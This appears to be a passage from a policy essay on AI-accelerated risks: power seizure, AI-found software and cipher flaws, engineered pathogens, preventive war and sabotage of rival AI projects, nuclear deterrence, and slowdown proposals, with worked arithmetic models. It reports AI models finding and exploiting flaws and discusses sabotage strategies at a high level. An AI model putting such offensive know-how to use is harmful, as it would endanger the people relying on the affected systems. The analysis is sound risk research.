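A determined leader might remove some of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues think the safeguards would still help, because many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. Contracts between companies and governments are also harder to undo, since neither side can change them alone. Slower progress would give people more time to agree on such rules before anyone had the means to break them.

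### Keeping decisions reversible

To guard against permanent lock-in, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years. The countries that founded Intelsat, an international satellite network, began with interim agreements. They started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. Starting with temporary agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

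If AI speeds everything up, twenty years may be far too long to wait for a law to expire. At nine times today's pace, twenty years' worth of change would happen in about two years and three months. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after AI systems had done a certain amount of computation.

Expiry dates can also end protections against dictatorship. A ban on private robot armies, for example, might lapse during a crisis, just when someone wanted to build one. It would be safer to set expiry dates for grants of power and make limits on power harder to remove. Even then, a ruler with a loyal robot army could ignore the date, so someone else must be strong enough to enforce it.

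Dividing authority between countries is one way to prevent a seizure of power. The chip industry depends on Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which would give them bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. They could increase it by building more advanced chip factories and data centres. Dividing authority between countries would do less to protect citizens from their own governments, because that also requires dividing power within each country.

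Governments could also postpone irreversible claims, especially in space. The sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so one country or company could turn a brief technological lead into permanent superiority by collecting that energy first. MacAskill suggests restrictions that would take effect only if an intelligence explosion began or the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments might accept such a rule now because it would barely affect them until then.

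## Cyberattacks and engineered pathogens

In AI Impacts' argument from catastrophic tools, AI speeds up the development of other dangerous technologies and widens access to them. The argument is mainly about the danger of too many people getting hold of a weapon, rather than the danger of only a few people controlling it, as in a coup. The usual examples are cyberattacks and engineered pathogens (viruses or bacteria altered to do more harm).

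Even if people rarely use the terrible weapons they have, the risk of an attack grows with the number of people who have them. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but only nine countries have any. Suppose that in any given year, one person in a million would use a terrible weapon if they could. An attack would then come about once in a thousand years if a thousand people could make the weapon, and about once a year if a million could.

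The premise about access would be just as worrying if access spread over fifty years instead of five, but the premise about faster development depends on speed. How to sort the argument depends on whether defenders can catch up, which neither premise establishes. The danger comes from the speed of change if attackers have an advantage only until defenders respond, and from the end state if that advantage remains after everyone has had time to respond.

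### How the balance shifts as both sides invest

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more in a conflict, whereas most discussions of a new weapon are about which side it favours. The paper models ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. In both models, extra investment favours attack while investment is low and defence once it is high. On land, for example, a thin line of defenders leaves gaps for an invader, but a large enough army can guard the whole border.

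The software case is easy to try with invented numbers. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attacker and defender each have the same chance, p, of finding any one of them. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker needs at least one that the defender missed:

chance of a usable flaw = 1 − [1 − p(1 − p)]^10

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
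|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

Attackers do best when both sides are moderately good at finding vulnerabilities, and have hardly any left to exploit when both sides are excellent at it. This pattern is relevant to AI because, as *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* points out, many uses of AI essentially scale up capabilities that people already have. A wave of successful attacks as AI improves is therefore weak evidence that attackers will stay ahead.

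Slower progress is not clearly safer here. If p rises steadily from 1% to 99% over five years, the attacker's chance is above 61% for about four of those years. At a tenth of the speed, it is above 61% for about forty-one years. Getting the defender ahead helps much more. If the defender finds 99% of flaws while the attacker finds only 50%, the attacker's chance drops from 94% to about 5%.

The example favors defenders because it assumes a fixed number of flaws and instant repairs. It also assumes that every flaw can be repaired, but some weapons may exploit flaws that can't be.

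### A technology that favours attack for good

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (2019) is the end-state version of the argument. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, which is roughly the world's current one, governments can't reliably stop small groups from committing crimes or solve global problems together, and at least a few people would destroy civilisation if they could.

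Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and nobody has yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His "easy nukes" thought experiment supposes that anyone could have built a nuclear weapon at home, in which case cities might not have survived the discovery. Real nuclear weapons happen to require materials that are very hard to make.

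Nuclear weapons that were easy to make would pass both tests for an end-state danger. Discovering how to make them a century later would delay the destruction by a century, and getting used to them would not protect a city. AI would bring the discovery forward by speeding up research, but under the vulnerable world hypothesis, a slower society would eventually make the same discovery.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more harm with guns, germs or hacking. He also worried about basing policy on very unlikely extreme cases. His request for data is a fair reply to people who think the world is already becoming more vulnerable, but Bostrom's paper doesn't claim that. It is a weaker reply to Bostrom's hypothesis, because one discovery can make destruction far easier with no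 trend beforehand, just as nobody could have predicted Hiroshima from figures on bomb damage up to 1938.

Still, the hypothesis is only that some such technology exists. Whether software, ciphers or pathogens are examples is a separate question, and the answer may differ for each.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found and exploited flaws in almost all the software the company tried it on. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency and two other agencies said in a joint statement that widespread use of these capabilities, including by cybercriminals and hostile states, was inevitable. If so, restricting access to the tools can only delay attackers, and the outcome depends on how quickly people fix the flaws they find.

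Suppose a large program contains 1,000 serious flaws. AI finds 50 a week, but the program's maintainers can fix only 20. After 20 weeks the AI has found them all, and anyone with a similar tool could still find and exploit the 600 that remain unfixed. The maintainers finish in week 50. If AI found only 5 flaws a week, they could fix each one as it came in, although the search would take almost four years. A slowdown helps here because the maintainers can't fix flaws as fast as AI finds them, unlike in the earlier example, where only the search limited the defenders.

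After week 50 the program is safe, as long as its developers don't keep adding flaws. If they add 25 a week and fix 20, the number of open flaws keeps growing by five a week, and no slowdown in AI would change that. The long-run balance therefore depends on the quality of new code. Developers can use the same AI tools to check code before they release it, when mistakes are easiest to correct. Anthropic's model also found a serious weakness in HAWK, a new scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The weakness affected no production system, so HAWK's designers could deal with it before anyone depended on the scheme.

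Writing a fix for a software flaw often takes less time than installing it everywhere it is needed. In April 2014 the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, announced a flaw known as Heartbleed, which let attackers read passwords and keys from servers' memory, and released a fix the same day. Thousands of organisations then had to install the fix and replace any keys that attackers might have stolen. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, which increases the risk to anyone who installs it late.

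Phones and browsers that update themselves can be safe within days. Industrial controllers and medical scanners may run for decades, and some can't receive updates at all, so attackers keep their advantage until the owner buys a new machine. Most of the danger from software flaws depends on the speed of change, but equipment like this could take longer to fix or replace than a slowdown is likely to last.

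### How long a secret has to last

Ciphers, which scramble data so that only someone with the right key can read it, illustrate how to compare the speed of a threat with that of the response. Two kinds, RSA and elliptic curves, protect most of today's web traffic. A large quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers, could break both. Mosca (2015) argued in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* that organisations need to replace these ciphers before anyone builds such a computer, and sooner still if their data must stay secret for a long time.

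He expresses this as an inequality. Data is exposed if

x + y > z

where x is the number of years it must stay secret, y the number of years needed to migrate to a new cipher, and z the number of years until someone breaks the old one.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, migrating to a new cipher takes 7 years, and the old cipher will be broken in year 12. Since 10 + 7 exceeds 12, some records will be exposed even though the hospital finishes migrating five years before the old cipher breaks. A record encrypted just before the end of year 7 has to stay secret until year 17, but anyone who copied the encrypted record can read it in year 12. All records encrypted from year 2 to year 7 have this problem. Earlier records no longer need to be secret by year 12.

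*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes an NSA warning that this kind of copying is already happening. A later migration can't retrieve copies that have already been made.

Digital signatures allow more time, because a forger usually has to break the cipher while people still trust it. For signatures, x is close to zero, so the hospital only needs to finish replacing the cipher within z. But if y alone exceeds z, everything that relies on the cipher becomes vulnerable at once. If a surprise discovery cut z from 12 years to 5, this would happen to the hospital, and it would spend two years using a broken cipher.

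A tenfold slowdown would raise z to 120 years and remove the problem. This danger therefore depends on the speed of change, provided the hospital has a secure cipher to move to.

### The discoveries of late 2026

Within a few days, AI research gave cryptographers two reasons to revise their estimates of z, and many people confused the two. One concerned the new ciphers that organisations are adopting, and the other concerned the old ciphers they are replacing.

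The new algorithms are post-quantum, meaning they are designed to resist quantum computers. The main US standards are ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which is used for digital signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography written by an internal version of Claude. One described a new quantum attack on the kind of structured lattices that both standards use.

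For lattices of a fixed rank, meaning a fixed number of components, the attack takes about n^(c log n) steps, where n is the size of each component and c is a constant. If the number of steps grew exponentially with n, doubling n would double the exponent. Here, going from n = 256 to n = 512 raises the exponent by only about 27%, so making the components larger adds much less security than cryptographers had believed. The standards, however, keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components.

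The attack also requires an impractical amount of computation. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers who saw the work two weeks early, estimates that it needs far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the weakest versions of the standards. Cutting that number by a factor of a trillion trillion would still leave more than 2^900. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) also concludes that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography. CIRG expects improvements soon, but considers it an open question whether they will reduce the computation needed to break real systems.

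The details of the other discovery are secret. The NSA and its partner agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect some cryptography now in use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat". A day later, the technology chief of Britain's cybersecurity agency told journalists that there was a new and valid discovery, "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's paper. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he wouldn't name the algorithms.

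In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the NSA's recommendations that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had assumed, that RSA may be good enough for now, and that ML-KEM and ML-DSA are fine. He is one well-informed engineer, and Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA guidance itself doesn't describe any of these algorithms as broken.

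Neither discovery is a reason to delay migration. CIRG recommends continuing, because far smaller quantum computers could break the old ciphers than the new attack requires. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, remains confident in its post-quantum standards and wants organisations to "aggressively accelerate" migration. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, also backed a faster transition.

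*AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM. Much of the world's other equipment will take years to switch. A US executive order from June 2026 sets deadlines of 2030 for key exchange in the most important government systems, 2031 for their signatures and 2035 for everything else. If an agency meets the 2030 deadline on its last day, a file that it encrypted the day before and must keep secret for 20 years will depend on the old cipher until 2050.

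Mosca (2017), in *Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk*, warned that hurried migration would be expensive and disruptive and would lead to vulnerable systems. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, has the same worry about the current rush and fears that important systems will go down during it.

A better way to shorten y is to prepare for the next migration during this one. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) surveys ways to replace ciphers without interrupting operations. If systems built this way cut the hospital's migration from seven years to one, then 10 + 1 is less than 12 and its records are safe.

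CIRG also encourages hybrids, which combine ciphers with different mathematical foundations so that an attacker has to break both. If each cipher has an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1%. Most ML-KEM traffic today uses a hybrid of ML-KEM and a 256-bit elliptic curve. If Valsorda is right about those curves, that pairing protects its users less than they think.

All of this assumes that some ciphers will remain secure. Their security rests on the belief that certain mathematical problems are hard, and AI could keep showing that they aren't. OpenAI has already refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how hard some logic problems are, and CIRG mentions that the refutation leads to slightly faster attacks on structured lattices. But Anthropic's model found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its results strengthen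 the case for relying on them.

In the worst case, people could fall back on ciphers such as AES, which require both sides to share a secret key in advance. Delivering keys in person would make online shopping very inconvenient, but banks and armies could do it. Anthropic's July attack worked only on a cut-down version of AES. Cryptography therefore looks like a poor candidate for a black ball.

### Outbreaks that outrun the response

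Arguments about engineered pathogens are harder to classify. The International AI Safety Report 2026 records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. This is evidence about access to such weapons, but it doesn't show how well people could defend themselves against them.

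Suppose infections double every four days from a single case, and doctors recognise the outbreak on day 40, when about 1,000 people have caught the disease. Without countermeasures, there would be about a million cases by day 80 and a billion by day 120. The first Covid-19 vaccines took roughly eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation. Governments and vaccine developers have since set a goal of 100 days, but a vaccine ready 100 days after doctors recognised this outbreak would arrive on day 140, after nearly everyone had been infected.

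But if masks, distancing and clean air stretched the doubling time to 20 days from the moment doctors noticed the outbreak, the same vaccine would arrive at about 33,000 cases. A fast vaccine is much more useful when other measures have already slowed the spread.

Slower AI progress would only postpone the day when someone has the means to cause an outbreak. It wouldn't change how fast the disease spreads from person to person. The extra years help if people use them to prepare. AI could also shorten parts of the response, such as vaccine design, but clinical trials and factories are harder to speed up.

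The end state depends mostly on defences that are already running when an outbreak begins. Air filters in offices and schools remove particles of any airborne germ, so they work before anyone knows that there is an outbreak. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If filtration halves transmission and good protective equipment cuts the remainder by 40%, each infects

3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9

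others, and the outbreak dies out by itself. Ten rounds of infection at 3 would turn one case into about 59,000, while at 0.9 a thousand new cases shrink to about 350.

If each infected person would normally infect six others, these defences reduce that number only to 1.8, and the disease keeps spreading. Filters do little against diseases that spread by touch, food or insects. People also take their masks off to eat and sleep, and the figures above are based on nearly everyone taking part.

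A more fundamental difference from software is that developers can permanently remove a flaw from a program and copy the repaired version everywhere at almost no cost, while nobody can repair human lungs this way. Each building needs its own filters, each person needs a mask that fits, and a vaccine against one pathogen may do nothing against the next. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result, that enough investment eventually favours defence, may therefore not apply to pathogens, or may hold only at a level of spending that no country would accept in peacetime.

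I'd put natural and moderately altered airborne diseases on the speed-dependent side, because a world with clean indoor air and quick vaccines could probably contain them. We don't know whether someone could design a pathogen that defeats all of these defences. If such a pathogen is possible and many people could make it, it would fit Bostrom's hypothesis.

### Head starts and permanent controls

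If attackers' advantage is temporary, defenders need a head start. Developers can provide one by giving a new model first to the people who maintain important software, then releasing it more widely in stages. This works as long as the head start is longer than the repairs take. Six months is plenty of time to fix a browser but almost useless for a scanner that a hospital replaces every ten years. The head start shrinks if other developers catch up quickly, since attackers can then use a rival's model.

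It can be hard to decide who counts as a defender. After the Heartbleed flaw became public, Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years and had exploited it. The agency denied this. The US government has a process for weighing whether to reveal flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of ciphers.

Secrecy also makes it harder for everyone else to respond. Soghoian describes experts who know the details of the December discovery but can't discuss them, while the public pieces together hints. Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume RSA was affected, but Valsorda thought RSA might work as a stopgap. An organisation with old equipment needs to know which is right. A short period of secrecy with a fixed end, like the two weeks before Anthropic's lattice papers appeared, gives defenders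 most of the benefit with less of this confusion.

If attackers keep their advantage, the danger outlasts any head start defenders get, and permanent controls are the main option left. Controls on materials are usually easier to enforce than controls on knowledge, which anyone can copy. Countries have limited the spread of nuclear weapons largely by guarding the uranium and plutonium that bombs need. Similarly, companies that make synthetic DNA can check who their customers are and refuse dangerous orders. AI companies can limit the riskiest biological assistance to vetted researchers, but only until someone releases a comparable model without that restriction.

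Such controls have to be very good. In the example at the start, cutting the number of people able to make a weapon from a million to a thousand still leaves about one attack every thousand years. Bostrom argues that stabilising a vulnerable world would take much stronger preventive policing and global governance, possibly including surveillance of nearly everyone. A government with those powers would be well placed to make its rule permanent, so it is very important to know whether a given danger requires them. Better filters and faster vaccines could reduce the number of pathogens that require such powers.

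## War over a rapid shift in power

A rapid change in military power can cause a war. A state that expects a rival to become much stronger may attack while it can still win. Political scientists call this preventive war. Institutions that react faster would not remove this danger, because leaders start such a war when they see the change coming.

Wars over a shift in power are puzzling because fighting destroys things that both sides want, so some division of those things should leave both better off than war. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, attributes these wars to a commitment problem. To prevent an attack, the state that is weak now would have to promise its rival a generous share for years to come. Once it became strong, it would have good reason to break the promise, and no court could enforce it. The rival foresees this and attacks. Powell finds the same problem behind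 some coups and civil wars.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that a large, rapid shift in power can lead to war even between states that know everything about each other's strength and resolve.

Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* contrasts a gradual shift in power with a sudden one. The Japanese and German economies grew quickly relative to the American one in the 1980s, but the shift was gradual and the United States never treated either country as a security threat. Iran's economy was not catching up, but a nuclear weapon would have made the country safe from American invasion for the first time. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The cases differ in more than speed, since Japan and Germany had also chosen not to build powerful armies.

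### How fast is too fast

In Powell's model, two states divide something valuable, such as territory, every year. Either can start a war instead, and the winner permanently keeps whatever the war hasn't destroyed. Let p be the rising state's chance of winning, β (beta) the weight both states give to next year compared with this one, and d the share of the value that war destroys. Powell's general condition then takes a simple form. War is certain if

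β × p(next year) − p(now) > d / (1 − d)

If β is 0.95 and d is 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.25. When the rising state's chance of winning jumps from 0.4 to 0.8 within a year, the left-hand side is 0.76 − 0.4 = 0.36, which is larger, so the declining state attacks.

The declining state does better by attacking now than by waiting. If owning everything for one year is worth 1, owning it for all years is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. Attacking now gives the declining state a 60% chance of winning the 80% that survives the war, which is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 20 = 9.6. If it waits, it can at best have everything this year, worth 1. From next year, its rival could expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% from a war and won't accept less, so the declining state gets at most 36%. Those later years are worth at most 0.95 × 0.36 × 20 = 6.84, so waiting is worth at most 7.84.

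Now suppose the same rise happens in two yearly steps, from 0.4 to 0.6 and then to 0.8. The left-hand side is 0.17 in the first year and 0.16 in the second, both below 0.25. War still breaks out, which is possible because Powell's condition is sufficient for war but not necessary. Krainin (2015) showed that relatively slow but persistent shifts can also cause preventive war, because the declining state compares attacking now with everything it will lose later. The test for a rise that takes n years replaces β with β^n and next year's chance of winning with the chance after n years.

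| Years the rise takes | β^n × 0.8 − 0.4 | Most that waiting can be worth (attacking is worth 9.6) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 7.8 | War |
| 2 | 0.32 | 8.4 | War |
| 3 | 0.29 | 9.0 | War |
| 5 | 0.22 | 10.1 | Peace is possible |
| 10 | 0.08 | 12.3 | Peace is possible |

The rising state ends up equally strong in every row, so the argument depends on the speed of change. Once the rising state's chance of winning stops increasing, the declining state gains nothing by attacking early.

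The five-year figure is optimistic because it assumes that the rising state lets its rival have everything in the meantime. If it would give up only 60% a year, the rise has to take 14 years. More patient states are harder to keep at peace because they care more about the years after the shift. With β at 0.99, the rise has to take 21 years even if the rising state gives up everything, so slowing the one-year jump tenfold would not be enough.

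The size of the shift matters as well. If the rising state's chance of winning never went above 0.65, the total rise would be no more than 0.25, and the shift would not cause a war in this model, however fast it happened.

Krainin also found that war may come only after a delay. A state that expects a rival's power to jump suddenly in three years has no reason to attack today, because it can have most of those years at peace first. A few peaceful years at the start of an AI race would therefore be weak evidence that the race was safe.

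### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang expect states to respond to such a jump with threats of sabotage, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). As Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) summarise the idea in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, rivals will sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, and because each state knows this, none makes the bid. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare MAIM to nuclear deterrence and say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

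Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, describes how the first state to build superintelligence could use it to build still better systems and improve its weapons, until even nuclear-armed rivals could not resist. A rival such as China might prefer to risk war before that happens. This is Powell's argument with p rising almost to 1.

MAIM depends on sabotage being possible without much destruction, and Powell's condition implies that less destructive attacks are more tempting. If an attack destroys 20% of the value, the threshold is 0.25, but if a cyberattack destroys only 2%, the threshold is about 0.02. A war that destroyed half of everything would have a threshold of 1, which no rise in a rival's chance of winning could exceed. Nuclear weapons help to keep the peace in this way. The figure for cyberattacks overstates the temptation, because a war in Powell's model settles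 the contest for good, while engineers can restart a sabotaged project.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash of RAND, an American policy research organisation, set out the variables that affect the risk of AI leading to preventive war. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds the odds of an attack highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. These are roughly the conditions in Powell's model, except that the study is about what leaders believe.

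### Reasons a state might not attack

A state can attack in time only if it sees the shift coming. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy research institute IAPS, predicts that China will follow American AI closely, because American projects probably aren't secure enough to keep its spies out. But even if China stole test results showing how good a model is, it would still have to guess what the model would do for the American armed forces.

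The declining state might also doubt that a large shift will happen. IAPS notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. Such doubt can prevent a war. Suppose the declining state in the example believes in the shift only after its rival's chance of winning has reached 0.6. Even if the rest of the rise takes one year, the left-hand side is 0.16, which is too small to justify an attack.

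Karl Mueller of RAND gives another reason in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use. Its leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private laboratory built.

Finally, force might not work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by another RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Their intelligence about each other's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Quieter methods such as hacking or bribing staff are easier but may delay a rival by only months.

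This objection counts against both preventive war and MAIM, since a threat of sabotage won't deter anyone if the sabotage won't work. It is less reassuring if leaders overestimate what an attack can do. Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe, and a state that is losing badly might accept damage to its own AI industry to do greater damage to its rival's.

The shift in power may also be slower than progress in AI. After AGI arrives, Mueller expects it to take more than a few years to spread widely through armies and economies. Even a brilliantly designed drone has to be built in a factory, and soldiers have to learn to use it. If Mueller is right, p rises over several years even if the software improves in months.

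### Could AI end nuclear deterrence for good?

A separate argument concerns the end state. Nuclear deterrence works because a country hit by a nuclear attack can still destroy the attacker's cities. If AI permanently removed this ability, by finding every weapon before launch or stopping every missile afterwards, the world would be more dangerous no matter how slowly the change came.

Powell's work shows why such a world could stay dangerous after power had stopped shifting. Suppose each of two equal states has a 65% chance of winning if it strikes first and a 35% chance if its rival does. A state that waits risks reducing its chance of winning by 30 percentage points, or 0.3. This exceeds the threshold, which is 0.25 when d is 0.2, so no peaceful division holds if both states care enough about the future.

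RAND researchers Geist and Lohn asked in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) whether AI could upset deterrence. The main worry, according to Government Executive's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), was that faster analysis of data from more sensors could convince countries that their nuclear forces no longer protected them. That belief could be destabilising even if it was wrong.

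The political scientist James Fearon argues against this in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random or keep submarines in large lakes, out of reach of enemy ships. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't be enough, because a country could smuggle a bomb into a port or send one underwater. Russia is developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

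Some arithmetic supports Fearon. Suppose a country has 300 warheads and an attack has a 95% chance of destroying each one. On average 15 survive, and if the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is about 1 in 5 million. Even with a 99.9% chance of destroying each, there is a 26% chance that at least one survives.

The calculation fails if one fault can disable every weapon at once. Two guests interviewed by Rodriguez consider a cyberattack on the networks between leaders and their weapons the most plausible way to do this, though they think it would still be extremely hard for an attacker to be nearly certain of success. Fearon replies that such an attack would disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would also have to destroy them or overthrow the government. States can protect their command systems by isolating them more thoroughly from outside networks and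 by sending orders with printed tables of random codes. These codes stay secure even if AI breaks every cipher, provided nobody steals the tables or uses a code twice.

Fearon concedes he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. His argument is also partly a guess about systems nobody has seen. Its strength is that a defender needs only one of many methods to work, so an attacker has to defeat all of them. Deterrence will therefore probably last in the long run between states that keep investing in it.

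Nuclear deterrence is less secure in the short run. If AI made a navy's submarines easy to find within two years, and replacing them took ten, as it might, the country would depend on its other weapons for eight years. Rodriguez's guests also mention that a very fast takeoff could create such periods of vulnerability. Most of the nuclear danger therefore depends on speed, although some countermeasures could leave a lasting risk. For example, a missile that needs no contact with its commanders after launch is safe from hackers, but nobody can call it back.

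The cost of deterrence could also lead states to war, however fast or slowly power shifts. In a variant of Powell's argument, states fight because a war would destroy less than they would spend on arming forever. Suppose two equal states each receive 0.5 a year and spend 0.15 on deterring the other, which leaves 0.35. If a war destroyed 20% of the total and each state had an even chance of winning the rest, each would expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 a year, with no rival left to deter. War between nuclear powers would destroy far more than 20%, so this argument matters mainly if AI makes war less destructive or deterrence much more expensive.

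### Making an attack less attractive

Slowing the shift or making it smaller reduces the reason for a preventive attack. In the example, a rising state that shared enough of its technology to keep its chance of winning at 0.65 could advance at any speed. It would have to share things it couldn't easily take back, such as copies of its models or data centres on its rival's territory. A promise to share the profits later has the weakness Powell identified, because the state could break it once it was strong.

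Transparency about AI progress helps if rivals overestimate it, but it can make things worse if their fears are justified. The newsletter Import AI points out the resulting dilemma for government advisers. Leaders need to know how powerful AI may become, but those who believe it are the most likely to consider an attack.

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree in their collection about whether speed is the danger. Kreps thinks the riskiest period is the one before AGI, when states don't know what their rivals have, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks the race is already making developers neglect safety, and warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. They describe different causes of war. A shorter race leaves less time for the misjudgment that worries Kreps, but it also makes the yearly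 shift in power larger, so her proposal would be risky if the final advantage were big.

States can also make sabotage less likely to succeed. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and keep working. This would discourage limited attacks without slowing American progress. But it wouldn't make a rival less afraid of that progress, and it might lead a desperate rival to attack earlier or on a larger scale.

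The most reliable way for a state to avoid permanently losing its deterrent is to keep nuclear forces that can survive a first strike, and to improve them before they become vulnerable. It can do this without its rival's cooperation, though agreements could make it cheaper, for example by banning attacks on nuclear command networks or limiting the number of weapons that threaten submarines.

Such agreements would have to last as long as the technology did, and inspectors would have trouble enforcing them. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection, note that military and civilian AI often work alike, so inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel whose standards, such as separate hardware or verifiable watermarks, would make military systems recognisable. Companies might join to keep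 access to government contracts. But a state that expected a decisive advantage from a disguised system would still have a reason to cheat, so states would need to keep survivable forces even with an agreement.

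## What slowing AI down does to each kind of risk

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published tentative plans for slowing America's leading AI companies. A month later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that slower gains in capability could buy a year or two for safety research and testing. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, lists the AI Futures Project's four options:

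- a temporary pause in improving the most capable systems, with all computing power serving customers;
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, 70% and 25% in the project's example;
- a rule that companies do their AI research with older models, for example ones from nine months earlier;
- a limit on the risk each company may run, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month in the judgment of outside assessors.

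The last limit allows more risk than it seems to. If three companies each ran a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe every month for 30 months, the chance that at least one of them would cause one is about 60%.

All four options involve delay. The benefit of that delay depends on how speed affects the danger and on what people do in the meantime.

### Speed and the hazard rate

The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Adding it up over a period gives the cumulative risk, and the chance of surviving the period is e^(−cumulative risk). A cumulative risk of 0.2, for example, means about an 82% chance of survival.

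Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use the hazard rate to work out whether faster technological progress makes a catastrophe more likely. Leaving policy aside for the moment, their model is

hazard rate = speed^ζ × danger at the current level of technology

The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how strongly the hazard depends on speed. If ζ is 0, speed doesn't affect the hazard, which comes entirely from being at a certain level of technology, as in Bostrom's state risk. If ζ is 1, each advance carries a fixed risk however quickly it comes, which makes this a step risk. If ζ is above 1, hurrying makes each advance more dangerous, as proponents of speed-dependent arguments claim.

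Slower progress also means that crossing any range of technology takes longer. The time needed for a short stretch is its length divided by the speed, so the risk of crossing it is

speed^ζ × danger × length / speed = speed^(ζ − 1) × danger × length

Halving the speed therefore multiplies the risk by 2^(1 − ζ). The table starts from a cumulative risk of 0.2 at full speed.

| ζ | Risk at half speed | Chance of survival | Risk at a tenth of the speed | Chance of survival |
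|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 67% | 2 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 82% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.02 | 98% |

Nobody has measured ζ for AI, and it probably differs from one danger to another. If terrorists can already design a pathogen with existing models, ζ for that danger is near 0, and a slowdown gives them more time to attack. ζ is above 1 for the danger from software flaws that AI finds faster than maintainers can fix them. The same slowdown could therefore raise the first risk and lower the second.

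### When delay changes only the date

The formula covers the crossing of a range. In an end-state argument, most of the danger lies on the far side.

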